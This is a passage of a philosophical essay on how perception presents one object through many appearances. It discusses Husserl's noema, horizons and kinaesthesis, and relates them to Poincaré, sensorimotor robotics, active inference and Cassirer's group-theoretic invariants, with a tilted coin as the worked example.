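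Past experience narrows the horizon further. A desk could logically have ten legs, but Husserl called this an "empty" possibility, because we know from experience that desks normally have four. If two legs are visible, it is a "motivated" possibility that the desk has two more. Someone familiar with coins expects a stamped design on the hidden face, but not a particular one. McIntyre and Smith call the beliefs behind such expectations background beliefs and point out that the perceiver need not be thinking of them. The horizon also includes a thing's relations to its surroundings, so someone who sees a coin on a table expects the table to continue underneath it.

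Suppose that she takes the thing to be a disc, walks 30 degrees, and sees the outline narrow to 0.43. She will probably conclude that it was an oval all along. She had anticipated 0.87, so her horizon explains why she gives up the belief that it is round. But the horizon doesn't explain what she means by "it", and Husserl needs the X to explain that.

### Whether the noema is a sense or the object

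Husserl's texts leave it unclear what a noema is. In 1969 Dagfinn Føllesdal compared it to the logician Gottlob Frege's notion of the sense of an expression, which can differ between two names for the same thing. On this reading, which McIntyre and Smith developed, a noema is an abstract meaning through which an act is directed at an object. Smith divides the relation between act and object into two steps, in which the act entertains a noema and the noema prescribes an object. In a hallucination nothing satisfies the prescription, but the experience is still as if of an object. The viewer is aware of the noema only when she reflects on her experience, so it doesn't stand between her and the coin.

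Aron Gurwitsch, Robert Sokolowski and John Drummond take the noema to be the object itself, just as it appears. Husserl's phrase for the noema of a perception, "the perceived as such", fits this reading. McIntyre and Smith reply that he used the phrase to separate the content from the object, much as Twardowski had. They cite his remark that a tree can burn but the perceived tree as such cannot. A defender of Gurwitsch might say that the tree as perceived is still the same tree, just as the mayor as a father is still the same man. But Husserl adds that the sense has no chemical elements and no real properties, which favours Føllesdal, because it would be strange to say this of a tree under any description. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves the dispute open and notes that the epoché complicates it, since Husserl was bracketing questions about what exists.

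The dispute affects how to explain why different appearances present one thing. If noemata are senses, the elliptical look and the round look have different senses, and the viewer sees one coin because both senses contain an X that prescribes the same thing. This easily allows for error. If someone swaps the coin while the viewer blinks, her experience can present one thing although there were two. But this reading still needs an account of what makes an X in one act and an X in another present the same object.

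If the noema is the coin as it appears, no such link is needed when every look is at the same coin, because each look already has the coin itself as its noema. The swapped coin is harder to explain, since the two noemata are then aspects of two coins. A defender can reply that, under the epoché, the relevant fact is that the coin appears as one, but must then explain what makes it appear so. Perhaps the coin is only the organised whole of its appearances, in which case its unity consists in the order that Husserl described as a horizon. Or perhaps it is one and the same thing that appears each time, and the order is only how we come to recognise it.

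### Whether anticipation presupposes identity

Someone who anticipates how this coin will look from the window already takes the view from the window to be a view of this coin. If so, her anticipations can't explain why she takes her views to be of one thing. The same worry applies to the X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes, as a first approximation, that two of a person's experiences belong to the same X if and only if she believes they represent the same object. This gives a condition for when she unites the experiences but doesn't explain why she does.

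Husserl can reply that his account is not circular, because it describes what it is like to perceive one thing through many appearances and was never meant to derive the thing's identity from materials that lack it. Although his claim that objects are "constituted" in experience sounds like manufacture, Smith notes that the German verb is reflexive. The coin constitutes itself, in the sense that it comes to appear with a certain structure of features. This reply still leaves part of the problem of unity unsolved.

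Husserl's work on time offers a more ambitious reply. He held that someone listening to a melody retains past notes, as Brentano had said, and also has a "protention" of the next one, an implicit anticipation that involves no judgement. In the same way, each look at a coin might fit what the last one led the viewer to anticipate, and the sense of a single thing might come from this fit. The Stanford article gives the idea some support, because it holds that beliefs about one's own experiences must rest on something already present in consciousness, and it refers to Husserl's studies of time here.

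Fit alone isn't enough, however, since a listener who correctly anticipates the next note still hears two notes. Complete fit isn't necessary either, since the tree that proved to be a stage prop didn't seem to turn into something else. A defender can reply that only some anticipations failed. The walker wrongly expected bark and branches at the back, but the thing stayed where it was and its outline changed smoothly, as the outline of one solid thing should. The melody needs a different answer, and the best candidate is that a coin's appearances vary with the viewer's movements in a way that notes do not. For the ambitious reply to succeed, Husserl has to find an order that only the appearances of a single thing have, and describe it without assuming that they are appearances of a single thing.

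### Whether there are bare sensations

Critics also doubt that experience contains sensations that need interpreting. *Sensations and Phenomenology* suggests that a serious mistake of Husserl's may have come from his "unquestioning adherence to the theory of sensation". On that theory, someone who picks up a baby's rattle receives separate impressions of sight, hearing and touch and puts them together herself. But according to the paper, people rarely if ever merely have sense impressions. They perceive the qualities of things from the start.

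Husserl could accept most of this. According to McIntyre and Smith, he left open whether sensations ever occur without an apprehension, and he held that any such experience would not be of anything. We find sensations only by abstraction, just as we can consider the pitch of a note apart from its loudness. We make this abstraction because something seems to stay the same when the apprehension changes. For example, people can switch between seeing a slanted rectangle and seeing a trapezoid while the display in front of them stays fixed.

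But perhaps only the light reaching their eyes stays the same, and light is not part of an experience. So the switch doesn't establish that there are sensations in Husserl's sense, though it doesn't rule them out. Much of his theory could still work without them, because the light at the eye could equally well limit what a person can take herself to see. But he would lose his explanation of how seeing a coin differs from merely thinking of one, since on his account the sensations in an act of seeing make the coin seem actually present.

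### Horizons in logic and probability

McIntyre and Smith gave the horizon a logical form by adapting Jaakko Hintikka's logic of perception. In this logic, "Ann sees that the coin is round" is true if the coin is round in every possible world compatible with what she sees. If she sees the tails side, the back may be heads in some of these worlds and tails in others. Her horizon consists of the possibilities that her experience both leaves open and motivates. Smith stresses that the same individual thing is present in both the actual situation and the merely possible ones, so the logic starts from the thing's identity.

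Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference*, translated more of Husserl's account into mathematics. Active inference is a family of models in which an agent receives observations, o, and infers the hidden states, s, that caused them. One matrix, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state, and another, B, gives the probability that one state will follow another. The agent also has policies, which are beliefs about possible courses of action. It revises its beliefs to reduce a quantity called variational free energy:

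F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)] ≥ −ln p(o)

Here q(s) is the agent's current belief about the states, E_q is an average weighted by that belief, and p is the agent's model of how states and observations are related. F is never smaller than −ln p(o), which measures how surprising the observation is, and the two are equal when the inference is exact.

| Husserl | Active inference | The coin |
|---|---|---|
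| Sensory or "hyletic" data | Observations, o | The outline's ratio |
| Perceptual experience | Hidden states, s | Disc or oval |
| Knowledge left by past experience | A, B and other parameters | How each shape looks from each place |
| Protention | Prediction | 0.87 after the walk |
| Fulfilment or frustration | Low or high free energy | Seeing 0.87, or seeing 0.43 |
| Horizon | "Trail set" of unsurprising continuations | The outlines expected along each path |

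Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent is 80 per cent sure it faces the disc. Suppose also that after the 30-degree walk it observes the outline predicted for the actual shape 95 per cent of the time and the outline predicted for the other shape 5 per cent of the time. The probability of observing 0.87 is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. If the agent observes 0.87, the surprise is −ln 0.77, or about 0.26, and its confidence in the disc rises to 0.76 ÷ 0.77, about 99 per cent. If it observes 0.43 instead, the surprise is −ln 0.23, or about 1.47, and its confidence falls to 0.04 ÷ 0.23, about 17 per cent. Surprises also change later expectations. In an example from Albarracin and colleagues, someone who finds spray paint on the back of an oak will not be surprised by it next time.

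This captures much of what Husserl meant by fulfilment, but low free energy is not quite the same thing. The first look, at an outline of 0.5, surprises the agent very little because the agent would expect that outline from either shape. For the same reason, it does not support the disc over the oval.

Albarracin and colleagues' mapping leaves out the noema and the determinable X. In the coin example, the modeler decides that the outlines before and after the walk come from one thing, by giving the agent a single persisting hidden state. The modeler could add a state for whether the thing is still the same one. The agent would then need probabilities for how the successive appearances of one thing differ from those of two things, and Albarracin and colleagues do not explain where these would come from.

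Matching hidden states to perceptual experiences also raises a problem. Albarracin and colleagues' table of symbols describes s as "hidden or external states", so s would include both the coin and the experience of it. Husserl thinks these differ in kind, since only the coin appears through adumbrations. It would be better to match the experience to q(s), the agent's belief about the states. Albarracin and colleagues come close to this when they describe the content of experience as the states the agent is inferring.

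Other researchers draw the correspondences differently. *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* links fulfilment to the matrix of preferred observations and the horizon to the matrix of habits. The first link looks mistaken, because someone can expect to find a scratch on a coin while hoping not to. *Time-consciousness in computational phenomenology* derives criteria from Husserl's account of time and argues that the belief-updating equation of active inference meets them, because the equation integrates past and future in the present. *Qualia as query act, the phenomenology of predictive error coding* describes the noema as "the intentional content or the object as it is meant", which does not settle the dispute between Føllesdal and Gurwitsch.

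Two papers from 2026 use other kinds of model. *Categorical AI phenomenology* uses category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them, to represent retention, the impression of the present and protention as three related families of maps. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* recasts Husserl's search for the essence of an object as a search for a sufficient statistic, which here means a summary that preserves whatever establishes the object as that object. For a coin, the summary might include its roundness and stamp, but these would identify a type of coin, not this particular one.

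*The Sensation Modulating Network* (2026) argues that to have an object, a system must be able to halt its action and attend, because otherwise it could not keep anything available to return to. It adds that an object must have more than one property, and is therefore something invariant across the senses. The argument concerns the architecture that directedness needs, and does not claim that halting produces experience. Even with this architecture, the system would need a way to tell that a round look and a hard feel belong to one thing.

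*The Limit and Its Ground* treats a horizon as a condition for anything to appear as a fact, and rejects the idea that the sciences of mind could ever inventory one. A model can still represent the order among anticipations. Albarracin and colleagues discuss agents that search a branching tree of possible actions and their sensory consequences, and such a tree can represent the two routes to the matching outlines at 49 degrees. But no model of a perceiver could confirm or refute the claim that a horizon makes facts possible.

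## The part played by the perceiver's own movement

A coin looks rounder or narrower as the viewer moves, whereas a melody runs its course however the listener moves. Husserl studied this dependence on movement in lectures he gave at Göttingen in the summer of 1907, published in German in 1973 and later in English as *Thing and Space*. He wanted to know how someone with only a stream of changing appearances could come to experience solid things in a space that stays put. He answered that the appearances change in step with the person's own movements.

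### What the visual field lacks

Husserl described the visual field as a flat, bounded expanse in which every patch of colour has its place. Petitot (2004), in *Géométrie et vision dans Ding und Raum de Husserl*, highlights an argument that this field has two dimensions. The boundaries of any patch are lines. A line divides into shorter lines, whose boundaries are points, and a point doesn't divide. Getting from a patch to something indivisible takes two steps, so the field has two dimensions. The argument requires no measurement. Patches stand out because colour changes abruptly at their edges. If it changed smoothly everywhere, nobody could tell the coin from the table.

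When a silver patch grows in the visual field, a coin may have come closer, the viewer may have leaned forward, or a flat patch may have got bigger. Husserl concluded that the visual field alone can't present things in space, and that perceiving them there also requires kinaesthesis, the felt course of one's own movement. In 1907 he spoke of kinaesthetic sensations, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that he meant the capability to move, an "I can", more than feelings in the muscles and joints.

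### If I move so, it will look so

Husserl grouped these movements into systems: moving the eyes, moving the head, turning the whole body on the spot, and walking. In the encyclopedia's example, someone hears a splash in a birdbath to her left and turns her eyes, head and torso together. Different combinations of the three movements would center the birdbath in her view, so one system can partly substitute for another.

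Husserl saw that a course of movement is linked to a course of images, even though no single posture is linked to a single image. A person whose eyes point ten degrees to the left may be looking at a coin or a cat. If the eyes turn ten degrees further left while the scene keeps still, whatever was in view slides ten degrees to the right. Petitot writes k for the posture and i for the image. We can infer nothing about i from k alone, but from any starting pair, a path through the possible postures determines a path through the possible images, except for whatever newly comes into view at the edge.

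Husserl thought that felt movement and visual images play different roles in perception. Suppose someone runs her eyes round the edge of a square, from corner to corner. At each corner the square fills her visual field differently, and each of these figures points to the next, which fulfils it. The feelings of eye movement also follow one another, but they don't point to anything. Husserl called the figures "appearances" and the feelings "circumstances". The feelings are therefore the condition under which the square looks as it does, and are not themselves appearances of it.

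Husserl also denied that the link between movement and appearance is causal. If a perceiver turns left and sees a birdbath, the turn has brought more of the scene into view but has not caused the birdbath to be there. The "if" and the "then" describe how experience is ordered for the person having it.

This order lets a perceiver tell her own movement from a thing's movement, although both can shift the coin's image across her visual field in the same way.

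| What she feels | What the view does | What she takes to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Her eyes turn | Everything shifts the opposite way | She looks round a still room |
| No movement | The coin shifts, the table doesn't | The coin moves |
| Her eyes turn | The coin stays central, the table shifts | The coin moves and she follows it |
| Her eyes turn | A coloured patch stays put in the field | She has an afterimage |
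| No movement | Everything shifts | Something carries her along, or everything else moves |

The last case is ambiguous. A passenger in a stationary train can feel that her own train has left when the one beside it pulls out, and she sits still whichever train moves. The fourth case lets a perceiver check Husserl's contrast between a thing and an afterimage by moving her eyes.

Viewers can hardly ever tell the tilted disc from the narrow oval by moving only their eyes and head, because these movements change the direction in which an outline lies but barely change its proportions. They have to change position. *Husserl's Constitution of Visual Space* singles out two whole-body movements in Husserl's account: approaching or withdrawing from a thing, and going round it. Going round lets the viewer tell the disc from the oval, and approaching lets them tell a small near coin from a large far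 one. For example, a coin 2.4 centimetres across and half a metre away spans about 2.7 degrees of the view, and so does one twice as wide at twice the distance. After the viewer moves 25 centimetres towards them, the small coin spans 5.5 degrees and the large one only 3.7.

Poellner reads Husserl as holding that only an embodied subject who can move herself could perceive a world at all. Experiments on animals and people bear on this claim. But Husserl did not think movement was enough for a fully objective space. A perceiver cannot walk away from her own body and look back at it, so the space she perceives alone always has a gap where she is. According to the encyclopedia, Husserl thought other people were needed to fill this gap, because they see her body as one among others.

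### The best appearance

People move to get appearances that show more of a thing. They turn their eyes to bring it to the centre of the visual field, where they see it most sharply, and they step closer or further back. The notes to Husserl's lectures include a heading for "the optimum of the visual field", alongside the special status of the null-position, the resting posture from which the eyes and head move. Husserl held that the best appearance depends on the perceiver's interest. A botanist, for example, needs to see details in a flower that someone who merely likes flowers does not.

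The outline of a flat coin has a width-to-height ratio of r cos t, where r is the true ratio and t is the tilt. The optimum is at zero tilt, where the outline's ratio is largest and equals r. So a viewer who walks round the coin until its outline is widest relative to its height sees its true proportions without estimating the tilt.

The outline also changes least when it is widest. A five-degree change in viewing angle narrows a face-on disc only from 1.00 to 0.996 of its full width, but the same change towards face-on widens a disc seen at 60 degrees from 0.50 to 0.57. This is some reason to call the circle the coin's real shape, even though the ellipses are equally its appearances. The reasoning doesn't carry over neatly to other things, since a cube has six faces and no single best view. Like any comparison of outlines, it also requires the viewer to already take the series to belong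 to one thing.

### Petitot's overlapping fields

Husserl held that views of one thing give us its identity only when we can pass continuously from one view to another, and that the judgement "this is the same coin" depends on this continuous transition. He pictured intentional "rays" running through the images. Each ray links a point in one image to the corresponding point in the next, and all the points on a ray present the same point of the thing.

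Petitot puts this into modern geometry, although Husserl held that such descriptions resist mathematics. He starts with a single image, treating the visual field as a sheet with a thread standing on every point. Each thread carries the whole range of colours, so colouring the field means choosing one place on each thread. Mathematicians call the sheet with its threads a fibration and the choice a section. An edge in the image is a line along which the chosen colour changes abruptly.

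Each position of the eye gives a new copy of the visual field. If the field reaches 50 degrees to each side and the eye turns 20 degrees to the right, a point at angle x in the old copy lies at x − 20 in the new one, and the copies share a strip 80 degrees wide. This rule glues the copies together along the shared strip. A chain of such rules, one for each moment, traces a ray, the path of a point through the successive copies. In Petitot's illustration, a small square window slides diagonally across a picture of a twelve-sided solid. One marked point appears at three different places in the window, and the ray identifies these as appearances of the same point on the solid.

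For eye movements, this partly answers the charge that Husserl assumes the unity he wants to describe. The rule x − 20 depends only on how far the eye has turned and holds for any contents. The viewer can therefore match the coin's old image to its new one without first recognising the coin, though she does have to take the scene to be at rest.

Walking is a harder case, because near points shift further than distant ones. When the viewer walks 30 degrees round the disc tilted at 60 degrees, the points on its face spread apart sideways by a factor of 0.87 ÷ 0.50, about 1.7. The same walk round the face-on oval draws its points together to 0.87 of their original spacing. Her steps feel the same in both cases, so felt movement alone can't supply the rule that connects these views, and she has to get it partly from the images themselves. Also, no point on the heads side of a coin is visible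 in a view of the tails side, so only a chain of overlapping views that includes the coin's edge connects the two. If someone swaps the coin while she blinks, there is no such chain, yet she still sees it as the same coin. Husserl could answer that she takes a continuous passage between the views to have been possible, but then it is her taking it to be possible that connects them.

### Poincaré on the changes we can cancel

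A few years earlier, the mathematician Henri Poincaré had taken the same approach to space. In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), he divided the changes in our sensations into those that happen to us and those that we cause by moving, which we recognise by the feelings in our muscles. We can undo some changes of the first kind by moving. Terekhov and O'Regan (2016), in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, give the example of a red ball that moves a metre away. Its image on the retina changes, but anyone who walks a metre in the same direction gets the old image back. Poincaré called a change that we can correct in this way a change of position, and any other a change of state.

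A change that the perceiver can undo by moving can look the same as one that they can't. If a coin facing the viewer turns through 60 degrees, the ratio of its apparent width to its height falls from 1.00 to 0.50. The same happens if somebody hammers the coin into an oval half as wide as it is high. Walking 60 degrees around the turned coin makes it look circular again, but no movement around that axis does the same for the hammered one. Poincaré insisted that a creature with no geometry could not work out beforehand which changes it could correct and would have to find out by trying. It would succeed most often with solid bodies, because they keep their shape as they move.

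On this view, space is what the corrections have in common. A ball and a lamp look different, but if each moves a metre to the left, the same walk corrects both changes, so the walk can represent the displacement regardless of which object moved. Two successive corrections combine into another correction, which gives displacements the structure that mathematicians call a group. The number of dimensions comes from the number of independent ways of correcting. In *L'espace et ses trois dimensions*, Poincaré tried to derive three dimensions from visual sensations alone, judged the result incomplete and artificial, and turned to the sensations of movement. In an essay that The Net Advance of Physics reprints, he called the body our "system of axes of coordinates".

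Walking after the ball restores only the ball's image, and the wall behind it now looks different. The walk could restore the whole view only if everything outside the viewer had moved together. A viewer who corrects for the ball alone has therefore already picked it out from the room.

Perhaps we can reverse this and use the corrections to pick out objects. The parts of one coin would then be those whose changes a single movement of the perceiver corrects together. When two coins slide in different directions, no one movement restores both images, so they would count as two. Husserl needed this kind of approach, which doesn't assume in advance which appearances belong to which thing. But it counts too much as one object. Two coins glued to a tray would qualify because they always move together, and so would the whole room while nothing moves. It also excludes a cat, which changes shape as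 it walks, so at best it is part of an account of unity.

### Measuring space without knowing one's body

Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is there something out there?*, turn Poincaré's idea into a procedure. They imagine a brain that sends commands and receives signals but knows nothing about its body, not even that it has eyes. They ask whether this brain can find out how many dimensions the world around it has.

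The signals S depend on the motor command M and the state of the environment E, so S = φ(M, E), where the brain doesn't know φ. For small changes,

dS = (∂φ/∂M) dM + (∂φ/∂E) dE

A movement dM compensates an outside change dE when the two terms cancel and dS is zero. To count the independent ways in which this can happen, the brain takes three measurements. It counts how many numbers it needs to describe the changes in its signals when only its commands vary (p), when only the environment varies (e), and when both vary (b). The dimension of the compensable changes is

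d = p + e − b

The formula works because a compensable change is one that either the environment or the brain could have produced. If the environment shifts the signals in a way the brain could also have shifted them, the brain can cancel the shift by making the opposite movement. Both p and e include these shared changes, so p + e includes them twice, while b includes them only once. The number of shared changes is therefore p + e − b.

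For example, suppose an agent on a rail faces a lamp on the same rail. One of its signals depends on the distance to the lamp and another on the lamp's colour. The agent's movement changes only the distance, while the environment can change both distance and colour. Together they still change only those two, so the number of dimensions that both can change is d = 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. The agent can undo a change of distance by moving, but not a change of colour, and in this way it finds that its space has one dimension.

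The Neurorobotics Project's *Source code for sensorimotor_dependencies.organisms* rebuilds the procedure step by step. The agent first keeps its command fixed while the environment changes, and sets aside any signals that don't vary, since these must come from its own body. Then it makes tiny random changes to its commands, to the environment and to both together, and estimates the three dimensions using principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique. The simplest of the simulated organisms is an arm with four joints and two eyes, each with 20 light sensors, in a world of three lamps.

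We can work out the right answer for this arm in advance. Each eye has three coordinates of position and three of orientation, so the two eyes have 12, and the lamps have nine. That would give 21, but moving the eyes and lamps together as one rigid whole changes nothing at the sensors. There are six ways of doing that, three translations and three rotations, so b should be 15 and d should be 6.

A companion paper by Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, applies a more robust version of the method to a simulated rat's head. The head has two eyes with 40 light sensors each, an amplitude sensor in each ear and eight whiskers, and its surroundings contain nine light sources. The researchers used a random matrix to scramble the 90 sensor signals into 300 inputs, and scrambled the commands in the same way. Sixteen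 numbers control the head, but they have only 14 distinct effects on the sensors, because the pupil and eyelids of each eye both change only the amount of light.

| Simulated agent | Own movement (p) | Environment (e) | Both (b) | Compensable (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, expected from geometry | 12 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Arm, sample run by the Neurorobotics Project | 10 | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| Rat's head, Philipona and colleagues | 14 | 27 | 35 | 6 |

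The rat's algorithm also found six independent commands that move the head rigidly, whereas random commands moved the head and eyes without coordination. This is impressive given that it started with 300 meaningless inputs. But the sample run on the arm gave an estimate of 4, and Philipona and colleagues admit that their first method needed "an unrealistic level of accuracy". The estimates depend on where one draws the line between a small variation and none. *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent* (2018) addresses another weakness, the restriction to minute movements, with a method that doesn't treat φ as approximately linear.

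The experimenters also help the agent more than the description suggests, by freezing the environment while it measures p. A real animal couldn't arrange this and might not notice if it happened. The agent also discovers no objects. The nine light sources in its environment move independently, and it learns only the six ways in which everything outside could move together. Philipona and colleagues say that extracting objects is their ultimate goal.

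### Agents that build a space of their own

Terekhov and O'Regan wanted an agent to acquire the idea of a displacement, not just a number. Their simplest agent has a single light sensor that a muscle slides from side to side inside its body. The agent registers the brightness and a feeling of where the muscle is, which it can't convert into centimetres. It scans and records the brightness at each muscle position. When the world shifts, it scans again and pairs each old muscle position with the new one that gives the same brightness. The list of pairs is a function, which they also call φ, though it is not the φ of the earlier formula. For a given shift, the agent gets the same list whatever the world contains, so the list represents only the shift.

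A single sensor would produce many accidental matches, so the main simulation has nine light sensors on a small retina that slides in two dimensions. The agent scanned scenes of 200 lights from different places and built up 8,281 of these functions. Once it had encountered a displacement with a circle of lights, it could recognise the same displacement when a square, a triangle or a star moved. It could also tell whether a circle had changed shape while the agent itself jumped somewhere else, which is close to what someone has to do to see that a coin is still round after she has moved. When the agent took an indirect path of up to four stages, the functions for the stages combined into roughly the function for the direct route, so it could treat the end point as the same place whichever route it took.

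For these agents, what counts as spatial depends on how they can move. The retina slides but can't rotate, so the agent treats a thing's position as spatial and its orientation as one more quality, like colour. An agent that could stretch its retina might count stretching as a kind of displacement. The Neurorobotics Project's third organism can open and close its pupils to cancel a change in the brightness of the lamps. According to the project's notes, this should add a dimension to the changes the agent can compensate for. Brightness would then count as spatial by Poincaré's criterion.

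Terekhov and O'Regan take this idea to an extreme with an agent that only hears. It has one hair cell, whose stiffness it can adjust, and its environment consists of chords. When a pianist plays a chord higher up, the agent can retune its cell to restore its earlier response, so it treats the musical scale as a space and the transposed chord as a thing that has moved. They conclude that the space we perceive may be a construct, and that physical space may not even exist. The second conclusion doesn't follow. The agent is right that pitches have an order and that chords can shift along it, and it is wrong only if it mistakes that order for the space people walk about in. But the example does show that compensation reveals the structure of certain changes, not what kind of thing is changing.

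Other agents recover more of that structure. In *Discovering space* (2018), by Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, a naive agent learns which places are neighbours and which distances are equal from experiences that either the agent or its surroundings could have produced. *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* (2018) treats space as the set of constraints that hold in every environment. In that paper, a simulated arm learns the positions and orientations its retina can take.

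### Seeing as a skill

In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) based a theory of seeing on how appearances depend on movement. They use the term "sensorimotor contingencies" for the rules that link movements to changes in sensory input. Some of these rules come from having eyes, since the image shifts when the eyes turn, expands when the body goes forward and vanishes in a blink. Others come from the thing seen. The coin's roundness corresponds to the way its outline widens and narrows as the viewer moves or the coin turns. On this theory, seeing is exercising a practical mastery of such rules, and it requires no picture of the coin in the head.

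They likewise argue that seeing differs from touching because different rules govern the input, not because a different part of the brain is active. In support, they cite devices that turn a camera image into a pattern of touches on a blind person's back. After some training, users can recognise objects and step back from something that approaches the camera, although the touches are all behind them. These results show that people can learn visual rules through the skin, but not whether the users' experience is like seeing.

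Critics object that the theory describes what we know about objects and leaves out our experience of them. Someone blind from birth could learn the cosine law for tilted discs and still not see a coin. O'Regan and Noë can fairly reply to this version of the objection that they mean a skill in use, not a set of facts. In an example from the same school of thought, feeling that a sponge is soft is being aware that it will yield if one presses it, which is different from knowing about sponges without touching one.

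The simulated agents make the objection harder to answer. Terekhov and O'Regan's agent uses its functions to distinguish a displaced circle from a deformed one, yet hardly anyone would say that it sees the circle. O'Regan and Noë similarly grant that a missile guidance system can master the rules for tracking an aircraft. They add that a perceiver is visually aware only if she also draws on her mastery in thinking, planning and speaking. This added condition then has to account for the difference between the missile and the person. But it concerns what the person can do with the information, whereas critics were asking why there is also something it is like for her to look at the coin.

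A defender of the theory can reply that its critics treat experience as something that movement and knowledge should produce. If experience is instead an activity, a full description of the activity is also a full description of the experience. This reply is more convincing for some features than for others. The softness of the sponge and the sense that the coin has a back seem to consist largely in what would happen if one pressed the sponge or turned the coin. The theory has more trouble with the color of an afterimage, because green and pink afterimages follow the eyes in just the same way.

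This problem affects Husserl less, because he never claimed that appearances consist of rules. In his account, the kinaestheses are only the circumstances in which the coin appears, and the coloured field presents it. He could therefore attribute the difference between green and pink to sensation and use movement to explain how colours come to present a thing. But his account requires uninterpreted sensations, which his critics doubt exist and which O'Regan and Noë hoped to do without.

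## Objects as what stays the same under transformation

Poincaré noticed that the movements we use to correct changes form what mathematicians call a group. The philosopher Ernst Cassirer (1874–1945) built a theory of perception on the same idea. He proposed that a perceived object is what stays constant while its appearances pass through a family of transformations. Such a family is an obvious candidate for the order Husserl needed, one that only the appearances of a single thing have.

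### Groups, orbits and invariants

Cutting (1983), in *Four Assumptions About Invariance in Perception*, explains groups with a block of wood on a desk. Pushing the block to the right and then backwards is equivalent to one diagonal push. Leaving the block alone also counts as a transformation, and every move has a reverse that undoes it. When three moves are made in a row, treating the first two as a single move gives the same result as treating the last two that way. A set of transformations with these four properties is a group. Cutting adds that the order of the moves doesn't matter for his block, but it can matter for turns. A quarter turn about a vertical axis followed by one about a horizontal axis leaves the block facing differently from the same turns in reverse order.

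If a group G acts on a set X, we write g·x for the result of applying the transformation g to x. The orbit of x contains everything the group can turn x into. A function f is invariant if its value stays the same under every transformation, and equivariant if its value changes in a matching way.

| Term | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Orbit of x | {g·x : g in G} |
| Invariant function | f(g·x) = f(x) |
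| Equivariant function | f(g·x) = g·f(x) |

In the last line, g may act on the values of f differently from how it acts on X. Suppose that X contains triangles drawn on a sheet and that G contains the ways of sliding and turning them. A triangle's area is invariant, an example from Corfield, in *invariance*. Its centre is equivariant, because when the triangle slides five centimetres, its centre does too. Two different orbits never overlap. If they shared a triangle, the group could move any triangle in one orbit onto any triangle in the other by way of the shared triangle, so they would be the same orbit.

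An object-centred description of a rigid coin is invariant, meaning it stays the same when the viewer moves, while a viewer-centred description is equivariant, meaning it changes in step with the viewer's movements. Corfield suggests treating a unified perception as an orbit of impressions, that is, the whole set of impressions that transformations can produce from any one of them. No single impression could supply that set.

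### Klein's geometries and the cross-ratio

In 1872 the mathematician Felix Klein used groups of transformations to organize the many geometries of his time. He held that a geometry studies the properties that a chosen group leaves unchanged. A larger group leaves fewer properties unchanged, so shapes that differ in one geometry can be the same in another.

| Geometry | Transformations | What stays the same | Coin and flat oval |
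|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Sliding, turning, reflecting | Distances | Different |
| Similarity | Also enlarging and shrinking | Ratios of lengths | Different |
| Affine | Also stretching along one axis, shearing | Ratios along a line | Same |
| Projective | Also perspective projection | Cross-ratios | Same |

The last column matters for the tilted coin. In a distant view, tilting multiplies the coin's apparent width by cos t. This is an affine stretch, and affine stretches can turn any ellipse into any other. The coin's outlines therefore share only the property of being ellipses, and the oval's outlines are ellipses too. The coin's roundness is invariant under rigid movements in space, but not under the transformations that turn one of its outlines into another.

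The cross-ratio is the main invariant of projective geometry. For four points A, B, C and D on a line, it is (AC × BD) ÷ (BC × AD), where AC is the distance from A to C. Four studs in a straight row at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 have a cross-ratio of (2 × 2) ÷ (1 × 3), or 4/3.

If the row instead begins one metre in front of the eye and runs off diagonally, the stud at position x is x metres to the right and x + 1 metres ahead. On a screen one metre from the eye, it appears at x/(x + 1), so the four studs at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 appear at 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The gaps between them are no longer equal, but the cross-ratio is (2/3 × 1/4) ÷ (1/6 × 3/4), which is again 4/3.

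To see why, take two studs at x and y. On the screen they are (y − x) ÷ ((x + 1)(y + 1)) apart. Each stud appears in one distance in the numerator of the cross-ratio and one in the denominator, so factors such as x + 1 cancel. The same cancellation works for every map of the form (ax + b)/(cx + d) with ad − bc not zero. These maps form a group once we add a point at infinity to the line. For example, applying x/(x + 1) twice gives x/(2x + 1), and x/(1 − x) undoes it.

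Studs at 0, 1, 2 and 4 have a cross-ratio of 3/2, so a viewer can tell that row from the evenly spaced one in a single look. But a row with studs at 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, seen face-on, produces the same image as the evenly spaced row receding from the viewer, and has the same cross-ratio. The calculation also assumes that the studs lie on a straight line, which the image can't establish, because points scattered anywhere in a plane through the eye look like a straight row.

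### Cassirer's argument

Cassirer had already written about Klein in a book of 1910. In *Ernst Cassirer y la objetividad perceptual*, Peláez (2024) traces the argument from that book. Cassirer held that a concept is a rule that connects the members of a series, and that the rule is not itself a feature found in each member. He was rejecting the traditional view that we form a concept by comparing things and keeping what they have in common. The concept of metal, for instance, leaves out the yellow of gold but keeps a place for some colour, some hardness and some density, much as a formula has variables.

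Cassirer extended this idea to perception in an essay that appeared in French in 1938. Aron Gurwitsch, who took Husserl's noema to be the object itself as it appears, translated the essay into English in 1944. Cassirer started from psychologists' findings on constancy. David Katz had shown that the colours we see as belonging to surfaces do not vary with accidental changes in the light. Christian von Ehrenfels had pointed out that a melody remains the same when every note moves up by the same amount. If we number the notes in semitones, moving the melody up adds the same number to each note. These additions form a group, and the differences between notes are invariant under it.

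Cassirer concluded from such cases that perception, like geometry, picks out what stays the same under transformation. In the translation that Corfield quotes, the possibility of an object depends on "the formation of certain invariants in the flux of sense-impressions". On this view, a coin's true shape is the one a rule assigns to it as its appearance changes. Cassirer linked this rule to Kant, who had said that the concept of a dog is a rule for drawing a four-footed animal in general, not a picture of a particular dog. According to Peláez, Cassirer thought we could understand such a rule as the group of transformations against which we consider an image's variations. Cassirer also took up William James's remark that we choose one of a thing's many visual images to be its real shape. The other images then count as departures from it.

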